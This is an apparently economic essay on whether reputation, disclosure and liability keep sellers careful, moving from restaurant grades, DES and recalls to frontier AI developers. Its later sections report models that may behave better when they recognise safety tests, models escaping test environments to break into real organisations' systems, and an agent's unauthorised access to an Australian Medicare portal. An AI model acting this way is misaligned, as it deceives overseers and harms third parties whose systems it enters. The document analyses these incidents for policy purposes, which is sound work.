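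Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Before the hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards reduced them by 20%.

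Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. The paper reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to the period from 1983 to 2009. The longer record includes a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked around 1994 and was linked by investigators mainly to contamination at a single egg ranch. Illness was already falling in Los Angeles before the county introduced grades.

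Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles, which had them. When Ho and colleagues applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found an apparent effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They report that the fall is pronounced compared with the centre and north of the state, but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain why salmonella in Orange County fell by 18% in 1996, two years before the first grade card. The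 outbreak better explains most of the drop.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reasonable evidence that diners respond to a simple grade on the door. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, also found that posting hygiene scores online reduced diners' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%. It is much less certain that the Los Angeles cards made the food safer, because the hospital figures were the main evidence that inspectors had not merely become more lenient. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure rules, reports evidence of grade inflation in San Diego and of large inconsistencies among inspectors in New York.

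Even the favourable findings come from a market where government inspectors produced the information and the county required most restaurants to display it in a standard format.

### What buyers of frontier AI can find out

A business choosing between two AI models can learn a lot about the mistakes it will see every day. Suppose a bank wants an assistant to answer customers' questions. It can take 2,000 questions from its own records, put them to both models and have its staff mark the answers. If one model gets 60 wrong and the other gets 20, the bank has good evidence about which is more accurate for its purposes, without having to trust anything the developers have published. Accuracy on routine work is close to a search good for a buyer like this, and an experience good for someone who simply starts using a chat assistant. Market pressure should work fairly well for this kind of accuracy,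 even for consumers who never test anything, if developers sell them the same model.

The same test is nearly useless for detecting rare, severe failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, the bank's 2,000 questions have about a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it. The bank is also testing only its own kind of question, so it won't discover how the model responds to someone who wants help making a weapon, and it has little commercial reason to test for that.

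Buyers depend largely on the developer for information about those risks. Frontier developers commonly publish a *system card* with a new model, a document that describes tests of the model's abilities and safety and gives some of the results. This is the kind of voluntary disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom analyzed, but it lacks the proof their argument requires. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that frontier companies' safety practices and testing procedures are often highly opaque. They write that checking a model's safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to outside evaluators the companies hire to test the finished product. An outsider can find it difficult or impossible to establish whether a safety claim is true.

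A system card is also less standardized than a restaurant grade. Every restaurant in Los Angeles faced the same inspection and was graded on the same scale, whereas an AI developer can choose many of its own tests and how to describe the results, so two cards may not be comparable. This also makes omissions hard to interpret. A developer may have left out a test because the result was bad, because it judged the test uninformative, or because it never ran it. Unraveling can't start unless buyers know what a safe seller would have shown them. Independent groups try to help by scoring developers on their openness and safety practices. These scores can expose a developer that publishes very little, but a company can score highly for transparency while disclosing that its model is risky.

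Public *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare their models, give buyers a common scale. The results are misleading if the problems appeared in a model's training data, because the model may then reproduce memorised answers. Faulty marking can also reject correct solutions. A business can avoid both flaws by writing its own test for routine tasks, but few customers have the expertise to write good tests for dangerous behaviour.

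Testing is even harder when a model can recognise a test. Los Angeles inspected most restaurants at random times, which was sensible because a cook who knows the inspector is coming can clean the kitchen that morning. A model that picks up on the artificial details of a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive. Good results are then weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Informed buyers also do less to protect other buyers, because a model that behaves well when they test it may behave worse for everyone else.

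Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about voluntary disclosure, arguing that thorough documentation would give responsible developers a competitive advantage. But much of that advantage comes from reducing the developer's exposure to lawsuits, so their argument is more about liability than about customers. If openness about safety won enough sales on its own, we would expect developers to be less opaque than Kierans and colleagues describe.

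Spence's point about misperception also applies with some force. Warnings about AI catastrophes are prominent, and people tend to overestimate risks that others point out to them, so buyers may not underestimate the danger. But frightened buyers will reward a careful developer only if they believe its precautions make a difference and can tell which developer has taken them. A customer who thinks all frontier models are equally dangerous will choose on price and performance, just like one who thinks they are all harmless.

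Some precautions make a product look worse in a buyer's own tests. A filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous biology will occasionally refuse to answer a nurse's ordinary question about infections. A hospital trying out the model can count those refusals in an afternoon but has no way to count the attacks the filter prevents, so a model with a weaker filter may look better.

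## Can harm be traced to the seller that caused it?

Buyers who can't judge a product in advance can still learn from other people's accidents, and a court can make a careless seller pay. Both require someone to notice the harm and then trace it to the product that caused it and the seller that supplied it, which is called *attribution*.

Any of these steps can fail. A company may never know that an intruder copied its files. The families of people who died in GM's cars knew about the deaths but had little reason to suspect the ignition switch. A parent may know that a painted toy poisoned their child but not who made it, because they threw away the box years ago. In the Odwalla outbreak, however, health officials completed all three steps in about three weeks.

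### The arithmetic of untraced harm

Some cases drop out at each step of tracing harm to a seller. Suppose victims notice half of the harms a product causes, link half of those to the product, and can name the seller in four-fifths of the remaining cases. They trace 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 of the harms, or one in five.

Chainsaw injuries are easier to trace than that, but suppose victims traced only one in five to the seller. The $25 guard prevents $100 of harm per saw, but a strictly liable seller would expect to pay for only $20 of it, so it would leave the guard off. Adding the guard would be worthwhile for the seller only if victims traced at least one injury in four. Market pressure would weaken in the same way, because buyers who blamed the saw for only a fifth of the injuries it causes would pay only $20 extra for the guard.

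A court can correct for this by multiplying damages. If p is the chance that a victim traces the harm to the seller, the court awards 1/p times the loss. With p = 0.2 and a loss of $100, each victim who traces the harm receives $500. The seller then expects to pay 0.2 × $500 = $100 per victim, the same as if every victim had traced the harm and received $100. Polinsky and Shavell, the best-known modern advocates of this formula, proposed it as a basis for punitive damages.

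A court has trouble knowing p because it sees only the harms that somebody traced. If victims trace one injury in ten and the court multiplies damages by five, the seller expects to pay $50 for every $100 of harm. That would lead it to fit the $25 guard, but not a $60 device that prevents the same harm. Buyers could make the same correction by treating each accident they hear about as a sign of several others, but they would have even less idea how many.

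### When the product is only one possible cause

Civil courts usually ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury. This test works for a severed finger but works badly for a disease or death that also happens without the product.

Suppose 100 people a year would develop a lung disease anyway, and fumes from a product add another 50 cases. Nobody can tell which patients the fumes made ill, so the chance that the product caused any one patient's illness is one in three. Every patient loses in court, and the seller pays nothing for the 50 cases it caused. If the fumes added 150 cases instead, the chance would be 60% for each patient. All 250 would win, and the seller would pay for 100 cases it didn't cause. If courts awarded each patient damages in proportion to the probability, the seller would pay the right total in both examples, though some patients would receive too much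 and others too little.

### When buyers blame the whole industry

Now suppose five equally large firms sell saws that look alike, and accident reports never name the maker, so buyers know only the average harm per saw. If one firm fits the guard, that average falls by $20, and buyers will pay $20 more for every saw on the market. The firm spends $25 per saw to earn an extra $20, while its four rivals earn the same $20 without spending anything. No firm fits the guard, even though it would save buyers $100 per saw, four times what it costs.

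Buyers usually know something about individual firms. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group whose members' records are only partly visible, so people also judge each member by the group's past behaviour. In an industry with a bad reputation, a firm gains less by behaving well because buyers will doubt it anyway. It is then more likely to behave badly, which keeps the industry's reputation bad. Buyers may also distrust a new firm because of what earlier firms did.

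Blame for unsafe products can spread to other sellers. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 212 recalls of toys and other children's products, many more than in earlier years. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) found that manufacturers with recalls sold fewer toys of the types involved, relative to their other toys, and that the damage did not spread to their dissimilar toys. But manufacturers with no recalls also suffered large losses of sales. Parents seem to have become wary of a kind of toy more than of a particular company. That may have been partly sensible if rival toymakers used similar factories and paint.

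The second scandal broke in 2008, when Chinese dairy products turned out to contain melamine, an industrial chemical that made many infants ill. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, estimated that the export revenue of contaminated firms fell by 84% relative to the national industrial trend. The effect on uncontaminated firms was 64% as large, which implies a fall of roughly 54%, about 30 percentage points less than for contaminated firms. Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms nobody had inspected.

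Bai and colleagues also found that less blame spilled over in countries where people knew more about the companies involved, and that new exporters suffered more than established ones. Both findings fit Tirole's account, in which buyers rely on the group's record when they know little about the individual. Shared blame gives firms a reason to police one another, since each can lose sales because of a rival's carelessness. It also means a firm can't fully protect its own sales by being careful.

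### DES and market-share liability

Courts faced the same problem with diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. About 200 companies, perhaps more, had made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists often dispensed whichever version they had. Decades later, a daughter could often prove that DES had caused her cancer but not which company had made the pills her mother took, so under the ordinary rules she would have lost against every manufacturer.

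In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California responded with *market-share liability*. A victim who sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold could recover from each in proportion to its share of the market, unless a company proved that it could not have made the pills the victim's mother took. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It used shares of the national market, and a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could show that it hadn't supplied the victim's mother. Courts in some other states, including Illinois and Iowa, rejected market-share liability.

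The rule works well when every firm's product is equally dangerous. A company with 20% of the market caused about 20% of the cancers and pays for 20% of them, so its bill matches the harm it caused. A company deciding whether to sell DES at all would therefore face the right incentive.

Market-share liability works much less well when firms can make their own products safer. If a saw maker with 20% of the market fits a guard, it reduces total harm by $100 per saw, but because it pays only a fifth of the total, it saves only $20. If the guard costs more than that, the maker leaves it off, as it would if buyers blamed the whole industry. This is one reason to be careful about extending the rule beyond identical products. New York's highest court declined to apply it to handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), partly because guns are not interchangeable and their makers' sales practices can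 create different degrees of risk.

### Who stands behind an AI system's mistake

Several companies and people besides the developer can contribute to an injury that involves AI. A deployer may have added its own instructions and data to the model, and the user chose what to ask and whether to act on the answer. Developers also hire contractors, for example to test a model before release, and a contractor's error can lead to harm.

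If a bank's AI assistant gives a customer false information about a loan, the customer will blame the bank, whose name is on the screen. The bank knows which developer supplied the model and can complain or switch to another, but it may struggle to tell whether the model or the bank's own instructions caused the error. A developer can therefore lose business over a mistake even if the customer has never heard of the developer, but only if the bank investigates.

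However, when a developer runs the model itself, the evidence can be unusually good, because a chat service can store the user's messages and the model's replies, along with the time and the account. Pharmacists in 1955 kept no comparable record. The lawsuits over deaths after conversations with chatbots show how much of a dispute such a record can resolve.

### The chatbot death suits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed suicide instructions and encouraged him. It is clear which company's product he used, but the parties dispute whether it caused his death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's response to the suit is that Raine himself was at fault for "misuse" of the product in violation of its terms of service. OpenAI also claims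 that he told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it, and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The full chat logs are under seal.

The death of Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, left stronger physical evidence. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports her parents' allegation that in January 2026 ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug over about 25 days. She died about two days after the last dose. The medical examiner attributed the death to epilepsy, and her parents' complaint cites a post-mortem test that found her level of the drug was about a fifth of the low end of its usual range. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI replied that she had used an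 older model, since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

The chain from advice to dose to death is fairly short here, and a jury can check most of it. In a suicide, the cause is easier to dispute even when the record is equally good. ChatGPT has so many users that some people who die by suicide will have discussed it with ChatGPT beforehand, whether or not the conversation made any difference. A transcript can show that the model encouraged someone, but not what that person would have done otherwise. Families try to show this with evidence about the person's earlier life. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026, say that police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named his long conversations with AI as a contributing factor, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias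 Habib* (2026).

The same conversations with a chatbot can also raise separate questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after exchanges with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the model's behaviour caused the killing and whether it caused the suicide were not necessarily the same question.

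OpenAI makes a broader argument in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It contends that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information it provided, and that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept the second claim, product liability would not apply, even if a victim could clearly trace the harm to ChatGPT.

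The number of cases is growing quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in a single week of October 2026, though not all of them concern deaths. As far as news reports show, no court had reached a verdict in any chatbot death suit by late November, so the legal penalty for causing such a death is still unknown. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that OpenAI asked the Florida court in late November to dismiss amended versions of the shooting claims. The suits have already brought OpenAI bad publicity, and Thubron connects changes to ChatGPT's handling of suicide to the Raine case.

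### Break-ins during safety tests

In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests that were meant to stay inside a simulation. Many of these tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli contractor that several competing developers use. The tests had internet access when they should not have.

Anthropic searched for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. Within a day of starting, staff had found intrusions into three organisations, the earliest from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions.

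Irregular told OpenAI about a similar intrusion on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta confirmed another in early August, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Google confirmed in September that its model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google had informed the companies but did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure, because they did no harm.

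Blame is hard to assign in these cases because the developer made the model that carried out the intrusion, while the contractor ran the environment that should have contained it. Anthropic writes that precautions on either side could have prevented its incidents, and that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The division of blame hardly matters to the victim if the law lets it recover in full from either company. The developer and the contractor have a contract and can bargain over who takes which precaution, much as Coase described. But if each can escape liability by blaming the other, neither has enough reason to check the connection.

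Outsiders can't yet say much about how to divide the fault. Irregular's review described "several" and "a handful" of cases without giving a total, and The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts found its explanations of the cause inconsistent. By contrast, when the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests, it published the number of incidents, when it detected them and which models were involved. Its monitoring had caught the activity three days after the test began.

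### The Medicare portal

In the clearest example of a harm that nobody outside the company noticed, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, was being used inside OpenAI to research medical spending. It retrieved some data that was not public, but OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

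Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The intrusion took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there opened the message about 36 hours later.

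OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing those affected, but should have informed them much sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search around 50 petabytes of data for further incidents.

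The logs were good enough to identify the culprit, but they belonged to the company that would have to pay for any harm traced to it. OpenAI searched them and reported what it found, but such disclosure can't be counted on. When its agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

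This changes the case for multiplying damages. The formula treats p as a fact about the world, but a developer that holds the only evidence partly chooses p. Suppose an incident has done $100 of harm, and victims have a one in five chance of tracing it if the developer keeps quiet:

| Damages the court awards | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The actual harm | $20 | $100 |
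| Five times the harm | $100 | $500 |
| Five times the harm, or the actual harm if the developer reports it | $100 | $100 |

Under the first two rules, the developer does better by staying silent, and the multiplier widens the gap. Under the third, it gains nothing from silence, and a slightly larger multiplier would make reporting cheaper. Even then, a developer might avoid searching its logs so it has nothing to report, just as sellers may avoid testing when they must publish the results.

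### Misuse and open weights

Logs are least useful to victims when someone else used the model. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal finds malicious software on its computers, but the software may not show which model helped write it. The developer may have the criminal's conversations on its servers, but the hospital doesn't know which developer to ask. An investigator who seizes the criminal's computer or a developer that watches for suspicious accounts might connect the attack to the model.

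Even those routes mostly fail when a developer publishes its model's *weights*, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer has no log of what it did. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the result. A victim who proves that AI wrote the malware might still be left with several possible models, each with many modified copies. The DES remedy would work poorly here, because free downloads give no reliable measure of market share and models differ in how readily they help a criminal.

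## Does the prospect of repeat business keep sellers careful?

When people trace a harm to its seller, a court can order the seller to pay, but customers can only stop buying. Losing their business hurts the seller only if it expected to profit from them later, so market pressure depends on how much future profit a careful seller can expect.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out what it takes for repeat business to keep sellers careful. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers attach no value to honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't see a product's quality before they pay, but afterwards they tell one another about it at no cost. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its customers in the next period.

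Firms still cheat if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because they have no future profits to lose. A firm can cut quality, pocket the saving for one period and close. Buyers who understand this can believe a promise of quality only if the price is high enough that a careful firm's future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare the part of the price above cost to "protection money". They find an early version of the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earn high wages because people trust them with precious metals.

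### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a careful seller earns a margin of m on each unit, and leaving out a precaution that buyers can't see would save it d. If it does so, there is a chance q that buyers find out by the end of the period and leave for good. At an interest rate of r per period, a profit of m in every later period is worth m/r today. Cutting care for one period therefore gains the seller d and costs it q × m/r on average. The seller stays careful if

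m ≥ r·d/q

A seller that planned to cut care in every period until buyers caught it would face the same condition.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 per unit and the interest rate is 10% a year. If buyers are certain to find out within the year that a seller skipped it, a profit margin of $0.20 per unit is enough to keep the seller careful. If the chance is only 5%, the margin has to be $4, twice the cost of the precaution.

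Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same premium differently. He first assumed that buyers always discover quality after one period, then relaxed that assumption by dividing the interest rate by the chance that they notice. He gave a safety feature as an example of something buyers may not notice even after purchase. In the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. A new firm that nobody trusts has to sell good products at the price of bad ones for a while, and it will do so only if it can earn the money back.

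Firms may now fit the hidden chainsaw guard, which none fitted when buyers had no way to learn about it. The guard costs $25, so with a 5% yearly chance of discovery the maker needs a margin of $50. The guarded saw then sells for $275 and carries $50 of expected harm, for a full cost of $325. The bare saw's full cost is $350, so buyers will pay the margin and the market will supply the guard without any safety law. But the margin takes $50 of the $75 that buyers would gain from a guard they could see. If the chance of discovery fell to 3%, the maker would need a margin of $83, and buyers would be better off with the bare saw.

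The formula has no term for the size of the harm. A seller needs the same margin to justify a $2 precaution whether it prevents $3 of harm or $3,000, unless the larger harm makes buyers more likely to find out or to leave.

A legal minimum standard can support market pressure by reducing how much a seller saves by cheating. If the law required a basic guard that accounted for $15 of the $25, a cheating seller could save only $10, and the necessary margin would fall from $50 to $20. Shapiro finds that raising the minimum standard makes good products cheaper in this way, although it also removes the cheap product that some buyers would have preferred.

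### How a margin survives competition

Klein and Leffler argue that a premium above cost can survive even though it attracts new firms, because firms compete for it by spending money they can't recover if customers leave. They might buy an expensive sign, or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. Firms keep spending until the premium gives them only a normal return on the investment. Advertising can work the same way, since even an advertisement with no information shows buyers that the firm has spent money it can earn back only by keeping them.

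A seller's incentive to keep a customer depends on the price minus the costs it would avoid by losing the sale. A company that spent heavily to develop a product can report a loss for the year and still have a lot to lose when a customer leaves, because the development money is already spent.

### When the threat weakens

If everyone knows that a firm will close on a certain date, the firm has no reason to take care in its last period. Buyers expect that and pay only for minimum quality, so the firm has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning holds only if buyers know the date. If the date is uncertain, the risk of closure only raises the margin needed to keep the seller careful. In the $2 example with a 5% chance of discovery, a seller with a one in five chance of going out of business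 each year needs a margin of $15 instead of $4.

Growth has the opposite effect, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose. If sales rise by 5% a year, the $4 margin falls to about $1.90. But rapid growth can also bring in customers who haven't heard about a firm's past behaviour, and Klein and Leffler say this makes cheating more profitable.

The threat of losing repeat business is weaker when customers buy rarely, because sellers discount profits more the longer they must wait for them. If customers buy once every ten years and learn only from their own purchases, the interest rate between purchases is about 159%, and the margin needed to keep a seller careful when detection is certain rises from $0.20 to $3.19. News reports and reviews help because a problem with one week's customers can drive away the next week's. A seller that makes one sale and then disappears has no future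 business to protect.

The formula also assumes that customers who leave never come back. If all of them are certain to find out within the year and leave, but return after one more year, the seller needs a margin of $2.20, eleven times as much as before. If half of the customers stay throughout, it needs $4.40. Shapiro's *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982) finds that the delay before good work is rewarded is enough to make reputation an imperfect safeguard. In its model, sellers who choose quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it.

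### Famous collapses in sales

In 1982 seven people died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had poisoned. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, introduced tamper-resistant packaging and handed out coupons for free Tylenol, and by Christmas the share had recovered to 24%. Polinsky and Shavell collect this case and others like it:

| Product | What buyers heard | What happened to sales or market share |
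|---|---|---|
| Odwalla juice | *E. coli* outbreak | Sales fell 90% |
| Tylenol | Deaths from contaminated capsules | Share fell from 35% to 5% |
| Audi cars in the US | Reports of sudden acceleration | Sales fell 69% |
| Suzuki Samurai | *Consumer Reports* called it unsafe | Sales fell 63% |
| Firestone tyres | Recall | Sales fell 50% |
| Perrier water in the UK | Benzene contamination | Share fell from 32% to 17% |
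| Gerber baby food | Glass in jars of peaches | Share fell from 72% to 52% |
| Mattel toys | Recall over lead | Sales fell 19% |

Losses this large would frighten any manager, but these cases can't show how often customers punish a dangerous product. Polinsky and Shavell chose them to illustrate that sales can fall, and journalists had reported them because the falls were dramatic. GM's ignition switch killed more people than most of the dangers in the table, yet GM's sales barely suffered.

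Customers returned to Tylenol after its maker fixed the problem. A firm that expects to win back much of its business in this way has a strong reason to fix a problem once it is public, but less reason to prevent it. Customers may have forgiven Tylenol more readily than they would have forgiven a careless manufacturer, because a poisoner was to blame for the deaths.

Buyers may have left Audi over a defect its cars didn't have. Its US sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to 22,943 in 1988 amid reports of sudden acceleration, which a US study in early 1989 blamed on drivers. Polinsky and Shavell use the case to show that beliefs about safety affect demand whether or not they are accurate. False alarms also reduce the reward for care, because careful firms lose customers too. In the example where a careless seller has a 5% chance of losing its customers each year, a 1% annual chance that a careful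 seller loses them to a false alarm raises the margin needed to keep a seller careful from $4 to $5.50.

### Share prices after recalls

Studies of car recalls avoid some of this selection by including every large recall over a period of years. Most of them look at share prices, which should reflect all the profit investors expect a company to make. If the price falls by more than the market's general movement would explain when a recall becomes public, the extra fall is an estimate of the whole damage to the company, including repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

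*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985), the first major study, examined 63 recalls and found that the companies lost an average of 2.48% of their share value over the eleven trading days around the announcement. The losses exceeded the direct cost of the recalls, and competitors lost value too. This account relies on the summary in an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018).

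Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a reexamination under the same title, reclassified some of the data and removed recalls so close together that the effect of one could contaminate the estimate for another. The remaining 29 recalls showed an average loss of 0.31%, too small to distinguish from zero. Competitors showed no significant loss either. A sample of 29 could easily miss a modest penalty, but the original 2.48% looks too high.

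Later and larger samples also show little sign of a general penalty. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 major recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* had not hinted at beforehand. Share prices fell, then recovered most of the loss about a week later. The lasting losses came mainly in 1977 and 1978, when the US road safety regulator was enforcing recalls vigorously, and at Chrysler, which was already vulnerable. Stephan's own analysis of 201 recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles, found no significant average effect in any of five time windows.

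A recall may harm a carmaker even if its share price barely moves. Carmakers recall cars regularly, so investors may have already allowed for the usual number. If so, the price will move only when a recall is worse than they expected. Customers also learn from a recall that the company is repairing the defect, which is better news than a defect left unrepaired.

Even a real penalty may not change decisions. Bromiley and Marcus multiply the loss by the chance that a defect leads to a recall and compare the result with what the company earns by selling defective cars. They conclude that the stock market deters defects only when enforcement is vigorous and a recall very likely. Managers also have to notice the penalty. A Ford finance officer observed that the company's shares fell on the day a court acquitted Ford in a trial over the Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank, and rose after Ford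 announced a quarterly loss and a dividend cut. He concluded that the share price was an unreliable guide to how the company was doing.

### Airlines after crashes

Passengers hear about a plane crash within hours and know which airline was flying. Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of an accident, but they can't insure against passengers staying away. That makes air travel a good place to look for the effect of market pressure on its own.

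*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared demand after crashes with the demand expected without them. It found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in the late 1970s, and weak signs of one afterwards. Airlines did lose share value, by an average of $4.5 million according to *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage). The same work put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline.

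Borenstein and Zimmerman describe the fall in share value as quite small relative to the total social cost of a crash. If a crash kills 100 people and each life is valued at $2 million, the loss of life alone amounts to $200 million. The airline's shareholders lose $4.5 million, a little over 2% of that.

Some passengers do switch airlines after a crash. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found that, among airlines that had not crashed, the stocks of those competing most directly with the crashed airline did better than the rest, as expected if passengers moved to them. But a crash also hurt the other airlines generally, which fits the shared blame seen among toymakers and dairies. *Mutual Forbearance, Representativeness Heuristic and Airline Safety*, which covers 1984 to 1997, found that when a large airline crashed, passengers did not move to the other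 large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers.

Passengers may be sensible to stay with an airline after a crash. A single crash is weak evidence about the chance of another, and passengers may trust the authorities to ground an unsafe fleet. But if passengers are right to stay, airlines have less reason to fear losing them, and much of the pressure for safety has to come from something else.

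Aircraft makers seem to lose more than airlines do after a crash. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He attributed part of this loss to market forces because regulation and lawsuits didn't appear to explain all of it. The estimate isn't directly comparable with the one for airlines, but a larger loss makes sense. An aircraft maker's customers are companies that buy expensive products over many years, employ their own engineers, and learn from crash investigators what went wrong.

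### What a frontier developer stands to lose

Frontier AI developers' customers suit this mechanism because they pay often. Subscribers pay every month, and businesses pay for the amount of text they process, so a developer can lose revenue quickly if they leave. Suppose a developer could save $2 per subscriber each month by cutting a hidden precaution, and subscribers had a 5% chance each month of finding out and leaving. At an interest rate of 10% a year, or about 0.8% a month, a monthly margin of 32 cents per subscriber would be enough to keep the developer from cutting the precaution.

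The chance of discovery matters much more than the billing cycle. If it is 0.1% a month, the necessary margin rises to $16 on a $20 subscription. The higher figure may be too pessimistic for everyday errors, since users catch many of them within days, but even 0.1% could be too high for a skipped test of whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

Much of a developer's spending on care is a fixed cost, so it helps to apply the formula to the whole company. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million a year, and without it there is a 5% chance each year that customers would find out and all leave. The developer will keep the programme if its customers bring in a margin of at least $200 million a year. If only a tenth of them would leave, the margin must be at least $2 billion a year. A large developer could plausibly earn either margin, so fear for its reputation might well be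 enough to keep it doing ordinary testing.

Repeat business is less likely to justify expensive precautions. If holding back a dangerous model for several months would cost $5 billion in lost sales, and again only a tenth of customers would leave over a premature release, the developer would need a margin of $100 billion a year for the delay to pay off. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might sincerely protect its reputation through cheap precautions and still rush a release.

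### How easily customers can leave

A consumer can switch from one chat assistant to another in a few minutes, though they lose some saved conversations and have to change some habits. Switching takes more work for businesses. A bank that had tested its customer-service assistant on 2,000 questions would have to rewrite the assistant's instructions for a new model, repeat the tests and perhaps wait for a contract to expire.

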